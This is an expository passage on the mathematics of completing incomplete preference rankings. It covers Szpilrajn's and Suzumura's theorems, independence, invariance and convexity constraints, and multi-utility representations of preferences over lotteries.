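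An agent may fill any single gap in a transitive ranking as it likes, but filling one gap can determine how it must fill another. If it ranks the clarinet above law with the extra dollar, it must also rank the clarinet above law without the dollar. In *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories*, Andrikopoulos (2017) says that one way of ranking a pair "covers" another when every tie-free completion that contains the first also contains the second.

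Arrow's lemma shows that if an agent has a gap between every two options in a group, she can rank the group in any order, ties included, and some completion of all her preferences will agree with that order. Someone with a gap between every two of five careers could rank them by drawing lots without contradicting her other preferences. In 2004 Suzumura extended the lemma to rankings that are not transitive, provided that the ranking has no strict cycle and that no chain of preferences links two options in the group. The lemma does not apply to the three options A, A+ and B because the agent already ranks A+ over A, which is why four of the nine ways of filling the two gaps among them fail.

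An agent might also want to decide in advance which options to treat as equally good. Akopian and Gorokhovik (2011), in *On extension of partial orders to total preorders with prescribed symmetric part*, show when this is possible for a ranking that starts with no ties. Each set of options the agent wants to tie is treated as one group. A completion with exactly those ties exists if and only if the strict preferences between groups form no loop, where a strict preference within a group also counts as a loop. If the agent ties law with the clarinet, the condition holds, and the only such completion puts law plus a dollar on top. If it ties all three options, the condition fails because it already prefers law plus a dollar to law.

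### What all the completions share

Dushnik and Miller showed that a ranking with gaps and no ties (a strict partial order) can be recovered from its total extensions, because it is exactly the set of comparisons on which they all agree. The proof relies on the fact that each gap can be filled in either direction. For any two options the ranking leaves uncompared, one extension ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher, so the extensions don't all agree on how to rank that pair. Minguzzi (2009) points out that this already follows from a remark in Szpilrajn's paper. The result also holds for preorders, with total preorders in place of total orders.

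Often a few extensions are enough. For the careers, two will do, listed here from best to worst: B, A+, A and A+, A, B. They agree only that A+ beats A. We can think of the two orders as the opinions of two members of a committee that ranks one option above another only when its members are unanimous. By Dushnik and Miller's theorem, every agent with transitive strict preferences and no ties ranks options just as some such committee would, with members who have no gaps in their own rankings.

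They called the smallest number of total orders that suffices the dimension of the partial order, and showed that it can be as large as one likes. A version of their construction uses fruit. Suppose that the options are an apple, a banana, a cherry, and the three possible pairs of fruits. An agent prefers a pair to either of its members and has made no other comparison. It has a gap, for instance, between the apple and the pair of banana and cherry. One way to fill the gaps, best first, is:

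apple and banana; apple and cherry; apple; banana and cherry; banana; cherry.

This order ranks the apple above the pair of banana and cherry. No total order can also rank the banana above the pair of apple and cherry. If one did, the apple would beat the pair of banana and cherry, which beats the banana, and by the same reasoning the banana would beat the apple. Each fruit therefore needs its own order in which it beats the other two together, so the minimum is three orders. With ten fruits, each compared in the same way with the bundle of the other nine, the agent needs ten.

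Minguzzi also applies the result to time in physics. Ranking events by which can affect which gives a transitive ranking with many gaps, because for many pairs neither event can affect the other. A time function fills all the gaps by assigning every event a time, with causes before their effects. Minguzzi shows that, if the spacetime satisfies a condition that excludes causal loops with some margin to spare, the comparisons common to all the time functions' orderings are exactly those in a slightly extended version of the causal ranking. Nobody thinks the causal ranking is defective because it leaves some pairs of events unordered. This is a counterexample to the idea that a ranking with gaps must be an unfinished version of one without them, though a causal ranking doesn't have to guide anyone's choices.

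### Infinitely many options

The three-step procedure needs a finite set of options, because sorting starts from an option to which no other is preferred. If the agent has infinitely many options and prefers each to the one before, no such option exists.

When the options can go in a numbered list, a different procedure works. The agent first adds every comparison that follows by transitivity, then goes through the pairs of options one by one. If a pair is still a gap, the agent ranks the lower-numbered option higher and adds every comparison that follows from that. The agent reaches each pair after finitely many steps, so the comparisons from all the steps together leave no gaps.

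The proof takes a different form for sets too large to put in a numbered list. Bossert and Suzumura give the following version.

1. Begin with a transitive ranking and consider the collection of all transitive rankings that extend it. Call one of these fuller than another if it contains all the other's comparisons and more.
2. Show that any ranking in the collection that has a gap also has a fuller one above it. If the gap is between X and Y, add X over Y, and also W over Z whenever W is at least as good as X and Y is at least as good as Z. The enlarged ranking is still transitive, and it reverses no strict preference.
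3. Take any series of rankings from the collection in which, of every two, one contains the other. Pool all their comparisons. The pooled ranking is also in the collection. For example, if one member has X over Y and another has Y over Z, the fuller of the two has both, and so it has X over Z.
4. Apply Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory. If every series of this kind has an upper bound in the collection, the collection has a maximal member, one with no fuller ranking above it.
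5. By the second step, a maximal member has no gaps, so it is a completion.

Suzumura's theorem then follows for any ranking without a strict cycle, because the agent can first take its transitive closure.

Zorn's lemma is equivalent to the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets, it is possible to select one element from each, even if no rule picks the elements out. Most mathematicians accept the axiom, but a proof that uses it can establish that something exists without giving any way to find it. Step 4 shows that the agent's ranking has a completion, but not how that completion ranks any particular pair.

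Proving Szpilrajn's theorem requires some form of the axiom of choice. Suppose there are infinitely many pairs of socks, the two socks in each pair are exactly alike, and an agent has no preferences about socks. By the theorem, there is a total order of all the socks, and taking the higher sock in each pair would select one sock from every pair. The other usual axioms of set theory do not guarantee that such a selection exists, so they are not enough to prove the theorem. If the agent allows ties, it can complete its ranking without choice by ranking all the socks level. But an agent with strict preferences must preserve them, so it can't rank everything level, and the general proof for rankings with ties also uses Zorn's lemma.

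In *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*, Zeller and Stevens (2025) prove Szpilrajn's theorem, the version for preorders and Suzumura's equivalence in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a formal argument, so there is little reason to doubt the mathematics. Their proof of the main extension theorem follows the one in Wikipedia. They also note a small overstatement by Bossert and Suzumura, who present the extended form of Arrow's lemma as a generalisation of Szpilrajn's theorem. Zeller and Stevens object that a completion obtained from the lemma may contain new ties, so the lemma is too weak to turn a strict partial order into a total order.

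They also show that an agent can complete its ranking without new ties exactly when it has already declared a tie between every pair of options linked by chains of weak preference in both directions. The holidaymaker does not meet this condition. She tied Porto with Oslo and Oslo with Bergen but never compared Porto with Bergen, so every completion of her ranking adds a tie between those two.

Because the proof that a completion exists relies on the axiom of choice, coherent extendability doesn't always mean that the agent, or anyone else, could carry out the completion. An agent with too many options to list may satisfy the standard and still have no method for filling its gaps, which is awkward for anyone who thinks it should eventually adopt a completion. Showing a violation is much easier. A strict cycle has finitely many steps even when the set of options is infinite, so a critic can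 always exhibit one in full, and the proof that it blocks every completion doesn't use the axiom of choice. On this reading, coherent extendability is mainly a ban on a certain kind of conflict, and the existence of a completion guarantees that no such conflict is present.

Preferences about risk involve infinitely many options even when there are only two prizes, because each probability between 0 and 1 gives a different gamble. These gambles are too many to fit in even an infinite numbered list. Further rules, such as independence, also apply to preferences about risk. They force comparisons that transitivity leaves open and can rule out every completion that transitivity allows.

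## Completions that must also satisfy axioms about risk and mixtures

Suppose the holidaymaker prefers Lisbon to Porto, and a travel agent offers her two coin tosses. Heads sends her to Lisbon in the Lisbon toss and to Porto in the Porto toss, and tails leaves her at home in both. She prefers the Porto toss. Her two preferences concern four different options, so they contain no strict cycle, and by Suzumura's theorem they have a completion.

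These preferences have no completion that also satisfies independence. Each toss gives a half chance of a city and a half chance of staying at home. Under independence, a completion that ranks Lisbon above Porto must therefore rank the Lisbon toss above the Porto toss, which contradicts her preference. She meets coherent extendability if transitivity is the only rule, but not if independence is also a rule.

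Independence can also force a comparison that transitivity leaves open. Suppose she instead prefers the Lisbon toss to the Porto toss but has not ranked the cities themselves. If a completion ranked Porto at least as high as Lisbon, independence would make the Porto toss at least as good as the Lisbon toss, contradicting her preference. Every completion that satisfies independence therefore ranks Lisbon above Porto.

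Whether she has already broken the axiom depends on how we state it. A one-way version requires her to have the same attitude to the tosses as she has to the cities. A two-way version also requires the reverse, and *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) treats this version as arguably the central idea of expected utility. The two versions are equivalent for a complete ranking, because she must then prefer one city or be indifferent, and the one-way version fixes her attitude to the tosses. They differ when the ranking has gaps. She has no view about the cities, so she satisfies the one-way version, but she violates the two-way version because she has a view about the tosses.

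### Aumann's utility function

A utility function gives every prize a number and ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the prizes' probabilities. The resulting ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence. An agent with gaps therefore has a completion with these properties if some utility function agrees with all its strict preferences and all its ties.

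In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Aumann showed that, with finitely many prizes, such a function exists if the agent's ranking is transitive, satisfies two-way independence and meets a continuity condition. The continuity condition applies to any three lotteries x, y and z. If the agent prefers every mixture of y with some share of x, however small, to z, then the agent must not prefer z to y.

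In outline, the argument starts from independence, which makes a preference depend only on the shift in probabilities from the worse lottery to the better one, such as moving ten percentage points from Porto to Lisbon. A utility function must give every preferred shift a positive score. If the agent prefers two shifts, it also prefers any combination of them, so the preferred shifts form a cone. The continuity condition stops the cone from coming arbitrarily close to the reverse of any of its own shifts. A flat boundary can therefore have all the preferred shifts strictly on one side, and that boundary gives the utility function.

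If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility. But a lottery can have the higher expected utility without being preferred, because the utility function also ranks pairs where the agent has a preference gap. Two years later, Aumann (1964) withdrew another theorem from the same paper because it was false as stated. He recovered it by assuming either that finitely many linear functions define the preferences or that a stronger continuity condition holds.

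Without continuity, an agent may have no utility function even if it has no gaps. Suppose a patient prefers the treatment with the lower risk of death, however small the difference, and cares about money only when the risks are equal. Treatments y and z both carry a 10% risk of death, but z also pays $100 to those who survive, so the patient prefers z. Mixing y with even a tiny chance of certain survival lowers its risk below 10%, and the patient then prefers the mixture to z.

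If survival has a utility of 0, survival with $100 a utility of 1, and death a utility of −M, then z has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1M. A mixture that gives certain survival with probability α has an expected utility of −0.1(1 − α)M. The mixture's expected utility is higher only if M is greater than 9/α, which is 900 when α is 1% and 90,000 when α is 0.01%. This threshold grows without limit as α approaches 0, so no finite M is large enough for every positive α.

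The patient's ranking is nevertheless complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that a list of utilities, instead of a single one, can always represent such a ranking, a result that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates. The first utility decides, and later ones only break ties. For the patient, the first is the chance of survival and the second is the chance of the $100. People who cross a busy road to save a dollar do not have preferences like these, but the ranking is internally consistent. The patient fails coherent extendability only if rationality requires continuity.

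There is reason to be careful about requiring the agent's own ranking, and not just its completions, to be continuous. Suppose that a strict preference always survives a small enough change in probabilities, and that a weak preference that holds all the way up to some mixture also holds at that mixture. Suppose also that the agent prefers x to y and has a gap between z and y.

1. Move probability gradually from x to z. At the start the agent prefers the mixture to y, and at the end it does not.
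2. By the second assumption, there is a last mixture before the first failure that is still at least as good as y.
3. By the first assumption, the agent cannot strictly prefer that mixture to y, or it would also prefer the next ones. The mixture is therefore tied with y.
4. If x is better than y, and a mixture of x and z is level with y, then by independence z is worse than y. So there was no gap.

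*Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) shows that full continuity rules out incomplete preferences, and notes that models with gaps therefore assume only one of the two usual continuity axioms. Someone who defends gaps can consistently require a completion to satisfy both axioms, but requiring the agent's own preferences to satisfy both would amount to requiring completeness.

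### Changes that should make no difference

Independence belongs to a larger family that Caradonna and Chambers (2025), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, call invariance axioms. Each axiom in the family requires that the ranking of two options stays the same when both undergo the same change. Their opening example concerns a bottle of wine and a pair of socks, to be delivered on various days. A consumer has three preferences:

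- wine today over socks today;
- socks tomorrow over wine in two days;
- socks in two days over wine tomorrow.

These preferences contain no cycle. But suppose a completion must also be stationary, meaning that delaying both prizes by the same number of days never changes their ranking. The first preference then implies wine over socks tomorrow and again in two days. Wine tomorrow is therefore preferred to socks tomorrow, socks tomorrow to wine in two days, wine in two days to socks in two days, and socks in two days to wine tomorrow. This is a cycle, so no stationary completion exists.

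In this case the consumer can find the conflict by adding every comparison that follows from delaying both prizes and then looking for a strict cycle. This works because delays commute, meaning that their order makes no difference (a delay of one day and then three is the same as three and then one). In *A Note on Invariant Extensions of Preorders* (2023), Caradonna and Chambers proved that, when the changes commute, every ranking that already respects them and has no strict cycle has a completion that respects them. The 2025 paper covers preferences that do not yet respect the changes, which have an invariant completion exactly when they and the implied comparisons together contain no strict cycle.

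The order in which we mix lotteries matters. If we mix a lottery half and half with Lisbon and then half and half with Porto, the result has at least a 50% chance of Porto, while the reverse order gives at least a 50% chance of Lisbon. Caradonna and Chambers avoid this problem by replacing mixtures with shifts of probability, which can be added in any order. They conclude that every transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies two-way independence has a completion that also satisfies it, as long as the axiom covers only proportions that are ratios of whole numbers. The result needs no continuity condition. An agent with gaps and the patient's attitude to risk can therefore have a completion that respects independence in this sense, even though no utility function fits it.

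### One extra unit

An invariance axiom can close gaps that neither it nor transitivity would close directly. Suppose that, whatever amount of some good an agent starts with, it prefers two extra units to none but has no view on one extra unit. Its ranking is transitive and treats all starting points alike. Transitivity alone leaves every gap open. One completion puts all the even amounts above all the odd ones and ranks larger amounts higher within each group. But that completion violates invariance, because it makes one extra unit bad for someone who has none and good for someone who has one.

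Now require completions to treat all starting points alike as well.

1. Suppose a completion ranks no extra unit at least as high as one.
2. Since starting points make no difference, it also ranks one extra unit at least as high as two.
3. By transitivity, it ranks none at least as high as two.
4. But the agent prefers two to none, and a completion must preserve this. So it must rank one above none.

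The same holds from every starting point, so each amount ranks above the one before it. "More is better" is the only completion left of those that transitivity allowed, so the single preference for two over none fills every gap.

Mabrouk (2018), in *On the extension of a preorder under translation invariance*, gives the general principle that if a complete ranking is unaffected by adding the same amount to both options, then whenever n copies of a change make things better, one copy does too. He also proves that, when amounts can be divided, a transitive ranking with this invariance has a completion that shares it.

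This example also contradicts a claim in the 2025 paper. Caradonna and Chambers state that a ranking of this kind contains everything on which its invariant completions agree if and only if its comparisons still hold after subtracting a common amount from both options. The agent's comparisons meet this condition. For example, it prefers five units to three, and also two to none. But all its invariant completions rank one unit above none, a pair the agent has not ranked, and this remains true if we allow fractional amounts, so the ranking must also respect division.

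The argument depends on the assumption that starting points are alike. Someone who wants a pair of shoes may prefer two extra shoes to none and have no view about one. The assumption fails for her because a single shoe is worth much more to her if she already has the other, so she can leave her gap open.

### When the order of changes matters

If the changes do not commute, preferences can respect the axiom and contain no cycle, and still have no invariant completion. Caradonna and Chambers show this with sequences of consumption, which we can turn into dinners. Suppose someone will eat either pasta every night from tomorrow or rice every night from tomorrow, and has these preferences about tonight and the nights that follow:

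- soup then pasta over salad then rice;
- salad then pasta over soup then rice;
- pizza then rice over curry then pasta;
- curry then rice over pizza then pasta.

Suppose the axiom is that putting the same dinner in front of two sequences never changes their ranking. If a completion ranks rice at least as high as pasta, it must also rank salad then rice at least as high as salad then pasta, and soup then rice at least as high as soup then pasta. But the first two preferences rank soup then pasta above salad then rice, and salad then pasta above soup then rice, which creates a strict cycle. The completion must therefore rank pasta above rice. By the same reasoning, the last two preferences require it to rank rice above pasta, so no completion satisfies the axiom.

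The diner's preferences contain no cycle, even with the comparisons the axiom adds. The conflict appears only when we ask how a completion would rank pasta and rice. Caradonna and Chambers therefore work with lists of comparisons that no completion can contain together. If one list contains a ranking of a pair and another contains the opposite ranking, they combine the two lists and drop the pair. An invariant completion exists exactly when this process never produces an empty list. If none exists, a critic can prove it in finitely many steps, as with a strict cycle, but the proof is an argument by cases instead of a loop. Caradonna and Chambers acknowledge that their condition may be hard to verify in practice.

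### Convex completions

Convexity is another condition on mixtures, which economists often impose on preferences over goods. It requires that if one option is at least as good as another, every mixture of the two is at least as good as the second. Suppose the holidaymaker prefers ten days by the sea to five by the sea and five in the mountains, and also prefers ten days in the mountains to that split. Any completion must rank one of the ten-day holidays no higher than the other. Convexity then requires the split to be at least as good as that holiday, but she prefers both ten-day holidays to the split. Her preferences therefore have no convex completion, even though they contain no strict cycle.

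For complete rankings, convexity is weaker than independence. If x is at least as good as y, then by independence a mixture of x and y is at least as good as y mixed with itself, which is just y. But convexity does not imply independence. The cautious official satisfies convexity, because she likes to hedge between two policies, even though she violated independence.

Convexity is also a much less plausible requirement of rationality, at least for goods. Someone who dislikes moving hotels halfway through a holiday may violate it, but it is hard to find fault with her. In *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026), Quah and Tang explain that economists rely on convexity because it helps guarantee that markets and games have equilibria. If a person's preferences have no convex completion, a convex model does not fit her, but that gives us little reason to call her incoherent.

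Quah and Tang identify exactly which preferences have a convex completion. They derive their condition, the separating property, by asking which of a finite group of options a completion could rank worst.

1. A convex completion ranks some member of the group worst, perhaps tied with others.
2. By convexity, every mixture of the group's members is at least as good as that worst member.
3. By transitivity, so is anything the agent weakly prefers to one of those mixtures. So are the mixtures of these further options, and so on. Call everything collected in this way the group's upper set.
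4. The agent therefore cannot strictly prefer the worst member to anything in the upper set.

The separating property requires only that the group has at least one member that the agent does not strictly prefer to anything in the upper set, because we do not know in advance which member is worst. The four steps show that every finite group must have this property if a convex completion exists. Quah and Tang prove that this condition is also sufficient for a convex completion to exist, and describe their theorem as a counterpart of Suzumura's for convex preferences.

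Testing each group directly would take too long. The test can skip any group with a member that the agent does not strictly prefer to anything, since that member could be the worst. But if the agent strictly prefers each of 20 options to something, there are 1,048,575 groups to check, and the number roughly doubles with each further option. Quah and Tang's algorithm needs at most 20 checks, one for each option. It starts with all 20, discards every option that could be the worst, and repeats this with those that remain. Every group has the property if the algorithm discards all the options, but the property fails if some remain and it can discard none of them.

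The smaller groups don't need separate checks because removing options can only shrink the upper set, so an option that could be the worst in a large group could also be the worst in any smaller group that contains it. Conversely, if some group lacks the property, the algorithm never discards any of its members.

She prefers both holidays to the split, which lies in their upper set, so the algorithm can discard neither and the property fails in the first round. Now suppose she still prefers ten days by the sea to the split, but her only other preference is for ten days in the mountains over two. The algorithm discards the ten mountain days in the first round, because two mountain days is not a mixture of the two longer holidays. It discards the ten sea days in the second round, when only they remain.

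The rounds also produce a completion. Ten days by the sea ranks first, all other mixtures of the two ten-day holidays tie for second, and everything else ties for last. This ranking is convex and keeps both her preferences, but it is very crude, which shows how little a completion has to resemble any view she would recognise as her own. When the agent strictly prefers infinitely many options to something, the proof uses Zorn's lemma instead, as the general proof of Szpilrajn's theorem does.

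Some preferences have a convex completion but none that is also continuous. In another of Quah and Tang's examples, a consumer's choices show that she prefers six units of one good to three units of another, and the three units to certain bundles just below the straight line between the two. A convex completion exists, but it cannot be continuous. If it were, she would still prefer bundles very close to the six units to the three units. By convexity, every mixture of one of those bundles with the three units would then be at least as good as the three units, but some of these mixtures are among the bundles she ranks lower. Quah and Tang use the example to refute an earlier theorem by Cherchye and colleagues (2014), which implied that requiring continuity added no further restriction in this setting.

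### Fewer completions, fewer open gaps

An added axiom can rule out completions but never create them. If it rules out all of them, the agent fails coherent extendability. If some remain, they still agree on every comparison that was forced before, and they may also agree on comparisons that were open.

| The agent's preferences | Completion with transitivity only | With convexity too | With independence too |
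|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon over Porto, but the Porto toss over the Lisbon toss | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each of two holidays over an even split between them | Yes | No | No |

In the first row, a convex completion can put Lisbon, the Porto toss and all mixtures of those two in a top tier and everything else in a bottom tier.

An axiom may leave a particular gap open. Independence does not settle the choice between law and the clarinet, because a utility function can rank B above, below or equal to A while still ranking A+ above A. In the example of the extra unit, by contrast, one preference and one axiom allow only one completion. If an agent in that position must also make every forced comparison, it must have complete preferences.

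This makes the requirement of acceptance, that an agent make every forced comparison, harder to defend. When transitivity is the only rule, an agent can reach each forced comparison by a chain of preferences it already has. The agent with no view on one extra unit has no such chain, because its ranking is transitive and treats all starting points alike, but neither rule lets it derive a preference for one unit over none from its existing preferences. The proof relies on how a completion would rank the two, and an agent that denies it has to rank them can reject that step. An opponent of completeness who wants to keep acceptance must therefore defend the division principle directly, as an axiom on rankings with gaps. An opponent who requires only that a completion exists can let the agent keep its gap.

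## Describing gaps with a set of utility functions

A single utility function cannot describe an agent that keeps a preference gap, because it ranks every pair of options, including those the agent leaves unranked. A set of functions can describe one if the agent weakly prefers one option to another exactly when every function in the set scores the first at least as high as the second. Such a set is called a multi-utility representation of the agent's preferences.

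For the two careers, two functions are enough. The table calls them u and v.

| Option | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ (law plus a dollar) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A (law) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B (clarinet) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Both u and v rank A+ above A, so the agent prefers A+ to A. B comes last under u and first under v, so the agent has no weak preference in either direction between B and A, or between B and A+. Together, u and v represent the agent's one preference and both its gaps.

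### One-way and two-way agreement

Taken alone, u agrees with the agent's preferences in only one direction. Whenever the agent prefers X to Y, u scores X higher, and if the agent were indifferent between two options, a function of this kind would have to score them equally. But u also scores A above B, which the agent does not prefer to B, so u alone doesn't show which of its rankings reflect the agent's preferences. Economists call such a function a Richter-Peleg utility, and *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) studies when one exists. Aumann's theorem on lotteries also establishes one-way agreement.

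The set containing u and v represents the agent's preferences, because the agent weakly prefers X to Y if and only if X scores at least as high as Y on both functions.

Ranking the options by the scores of a function that agrees one way gives a completion. The function u gives the completion with B last, and v gives the one with B first. Weighted averages of u and v give all five completions. If u has weight w, between 0 and 1, and v has weight 1 − w, the scores of A+, A and B are 2 + w, 1 + w and 3 − 2w. B comes first if w is below ⅓, ties with A+ at ⅓, falls between A+ and A if w is between ⅓ and ⅔, ties with A at ⅔, and comes last if w is above ⅔.

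### Plain options

When the options involve no probabilities, a ranking with gaps has a multi-utility representation as long as it is transitive and ranks each option at least as good as itself. For each option Z, let one function score an option 1 if the agent finds it at least as good as Z, and 0 otherwise. If the agent weakly prefers X to Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as every option that Y is at least as good as, so no function scores X below Y. If the agent does not weakly prefer X to Y, the function for Y scores Y 1 and X 0. So the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every function scores X at least as high as Y.

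In the career example, this recipe gives three functions, which score A+, A and B as (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Together they describe the agent's preferences as well as u and v do. But only the first gives a completion, because the other two tie A+ with A. So a set of functions can represent an agent's preferences exactly even when some of its members tie options that the agent ranks.

Economists usually want more than this, such as continuous functions, so that small changes in an option make only small changes in its score. Ok (2002), *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, gave each option a list of numbers instead of one and proved continuous versions for preferences that are "not too incomplete". Evren and Ok (2011), *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, allowed sets of any size and found the requirements "surprisingly weak",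 except when the set has to be finite.

In the fruit example, an agent prefers any pair of fruits to either of its members and makes no other comparison. Three utility functions describe this agent, one each for the apple, the banana and the cherry. Each function assigns a bundle 1 if it contains that fruit and 0 if not. The apple scores (1, 0, 0) and the pair of banana and cherry scores (0, 1, 1), so there is a gap between them because each scores higher than the other on at least one function. Two functions cannot describe this agent, because the ranking has dimension three in Dushnik and Miller's sense.

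In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) uses no lotteries to construct the family of all functions that never reverse a weak preference. In the careers example, this family contains every function that scores A+ at least as high as A. Aryal proves that, with finitely many options, the functions in this family all agree on exactly the agent's own comparisons and those that follow from them by transitivity.

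An agent may need several functions even if it has no gaps. One example is the patient who looks first at the risk of death and only then at money. Suppose treatments can carry any risk below 100%, and each comes with or without $100 for survivors. The patient ranks every pair, but no single function represents the ranking. Such a function would need a separate interval on the number line for each level of risk, running from the score without the $100 to the score with it. These intervals could not overlap, and the line has room for only as many separate intervals as we could put in a numbered list, even an endless one. There are more levels of risk than that. The yes-or-no functions still represent the ranking because it is transitive. So needing more than one function does not show that an agent has gaps.

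### Lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern anticipated a theory of this kind for lotteries in 1944. They wrote that dropping completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they thought more complicated and less satisfactory, and they did not work it out. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, did. For lotteries p and q, their representation is:

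p is weakly preferred to q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

Here U is a set of utility functions on the prizes, and E_p(u) is the expected utility of p under u. The theorem assumes that the set of prizes is compact, which is true of any finite set and of any range of sums of money that includes its two end points. Under that assumption, a transitive ranking in which each lottery is at least as good as itself has such a representation by continuous functions if and only if it satisfies two axioms. The first is the one-way version of independence, which says that a weak preference between two lotteries still holds after both are mixed with a third in the same proportion. The second is continuity, which says that if p₁ is at least as good as q₁, p₂ as q₂, and so on, and the two sequences converge, then the limit of the p's is at least as good as the limit of the q's.

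Continuity makes one-way independence as strong as the two-way version. The holidaymaker prefers a coin toss for Lisbon to a coin toss for Porto, with tails leaving her at home, but has no view about the cities themselves. She satisfies one-way independence but cannot also satisfy continuity and transitivity across all her lotteries.

1. Mix both tosses with a one-third share of Lisbon. By independence, a ⅔ chance of Lisbon is at least as good as a lottery that gives Lisbon, Porto and home a third each.
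2. Mix both tosses with a one-third share of Porto instead. That same three-way lottery is at least as good as a ⅔ chance of Porto.
3. By transitivity, a ⅔ chance of Lisbon is at least as good as a ⅔ chance of Porto.
4. Repeating the steps raises the chance to ⅘, then 8⁄9, then 16⁄17. By continuity, Lisbon for certain is at least as good as Porto for certain.

The rest of the proof, which the 2002 draft of *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* gives in full, resembles Aumann's. Continuity makes the cone of weakly preferred shifts closed. Aumann needed only one flat boundary, but Dubra and colleagues use every flat boundary that has no weakly preferred shift on its wrong side. If the agent does not weakly prefer p to q, the shift from q to p lies outside the cone, and one of these boundaries separates it from the cone. That boundary gives a utility function under which p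 has lower expected utility than q.

Without continuity, the representation can fail no matter how many utility functions we allow. The patient prefers treatment z to treatment y, but prefers any mixture of y with some chance of certain survival to z. Suppose a set of utility functions represented these preferences. Each function would score every such mixture at least as high as z. As the chance of certain survival shrinks to zero, the mixture's expected utility approaches that of y, so each function would also score y at least as high as z. The patient would then weakly prefer y to z, which contradicts the preference for z over y. The yes-or-no functions could describe this patient earlier only because that representation did not require averaging their scores.

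The strength of the continuity condition the theorem needs depends on the prizes. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* considers a weaker condition that concerns only mixtures of given lotteries. This condition is enough when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions, but not always when it has more. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) extends the theorem to arbitrary sets of prizes, for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, and also represents rankings that satisfy independence but may not be transitive.

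### In what sense the set is unique

A standard utility function on lotteries is unique up to its zero point and unit. The uniqueness theorem of Dubra and colleagues extends this to sets of utility functions. Each set generates a larger set, which contains every function you can make from the original ones by multiplying by non-negative numbers, adding functions together, adding constants, and taking limits. Two sets describe the same preferences if and only if they generate the same larger set.

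Adding u + v to the set containing u and v doesn't change the agent's preferences, because any lottery that does at least as well as another under both u and v also does at least as well under their sum. Adding the function with scores (1, 1, 0) does change them. Suppose the agent can choose between A for certain and a coin toss between A+ and B.

| Function | A for certain | Toss between A+ and B |
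|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 2 |
| v | 1 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent described by u and v prefers the toss. If we add the third function, the agent has a gap. The three yes-or-no functions describe an agent with even more gaps, who prefers one gamble to another only if it moves probability from A to A+ and leaves the chance of B unchanged. All these agents have the same preferences among the three careers. The particular numbers in u and v represented only an order when the options were plain, but now they also represent preferences between gambles.

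The table also shows that u scores the toss and A equally, although the agent described by u and v strictly prefers the toss. So u yields a completion of the agent's preferences among the careers but not among gambles on them. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren 2012) contrasts the 2004 theorem with a stricter representation, in which every function in the set preserves both ties and strict preferences, and identifies which rankings have one. Under the 2004 theorem, whenever the agent strictly prefers one option to another, at least one function in the set scores it higher. To get a single function that reflects all the strict preferences, Dubra and colleagues take a list of functions from the set that comes arbitrarily close to every member and add them up with shrinking weights. For u and v a plain sum is enough, and it scores the toss 4.5 and A 3.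 Any agent that meets the theorem's axioms therefore has a completion that satisfies independence and continuity.

### When beliefs are unsettled too

Lotteries come with known probabilities, but in most decisions an agent also has to judge how likely things are, so a gap may come from its beliefs, its values or both. Each function in the set should then combine a probability for every state of the world with a utility for every prize. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, asks when an incomplete ranking can be represented by a set of such pairs, for finitely many states and prizes.

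Nau first drops two of the usual assumptions, completeness and state-independence. State-independence requires roughly that if the agent prefers one prize to another given an event whose probability it puts above zero, it has the same preference given any other event. The remaining axioms yield a closed, convex set of functions, each of which may value a prize differently in different states. He then restores state-independence. With completeness, this would reduce the set to one probability-utility pair. Without completeness, it guarantees only that at least one such pair never reverses the agent's weak preferences, so if the agent weakly prefers one option to another, the pair ranks the first at least as high as the second.

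Nau's example of the difficulty translates into a race with three horses, Red, Green and Blue. A ticket pays nothing if Red wins, a bicycle if Green wins and a car if Blue wins. Let nothing have utility 0 and the car utility 1, so that a 50% chance of the car is worth 0.5. Write T for the expected utility of the ticket and b for the utility of the bicycle. The agent gives each horse at least a 10% chance, finds the ticket at least as good as a 50% chance of the car, and makes two more comparisons between gambles, which amount to these conditions:

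- T − 0.5 ≥ P(Red) × (0.9 − b);
- T − 0.5 ≥ P(Green) × (b − 0.1).

The right-hand side of the upper line is positive if b is below 0.9, and that of the lower line is positive if b is 0.9 or more, so T exceeds 0.5 in both cases. Nau calculates that the lowest value any agreeing pair can give the ticket is about 0.564. But the axioms do not commit the agent to valuing the ticket above 0.5, because a function that values the bicycle at 0.9 if Red wins and 0.1 if Green wins satisfies both lines with T at exactly 0.5. State-independence ought to exclude this function, but the axiom can only carry a comparison from one event to another, and this agent has made no informative comparison between the bicycle and a chance of the car.

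So the agent may have a gap between the ticket and a 54% chance of the car, although every agreeing pair ranks the ticket higher. The comparison is forced, but the agent has not made it and cannot derive it from the axioms. Teddy Seidenfeld proposed requiring such comparisons by indirect reasoning, so that an agent must affirm a preference whenever the opposite preference would break an axiom. Nau replies that dropping completeness is meant to let an agent judge two options non-comparable, so ruling out one preference need not establish the other.

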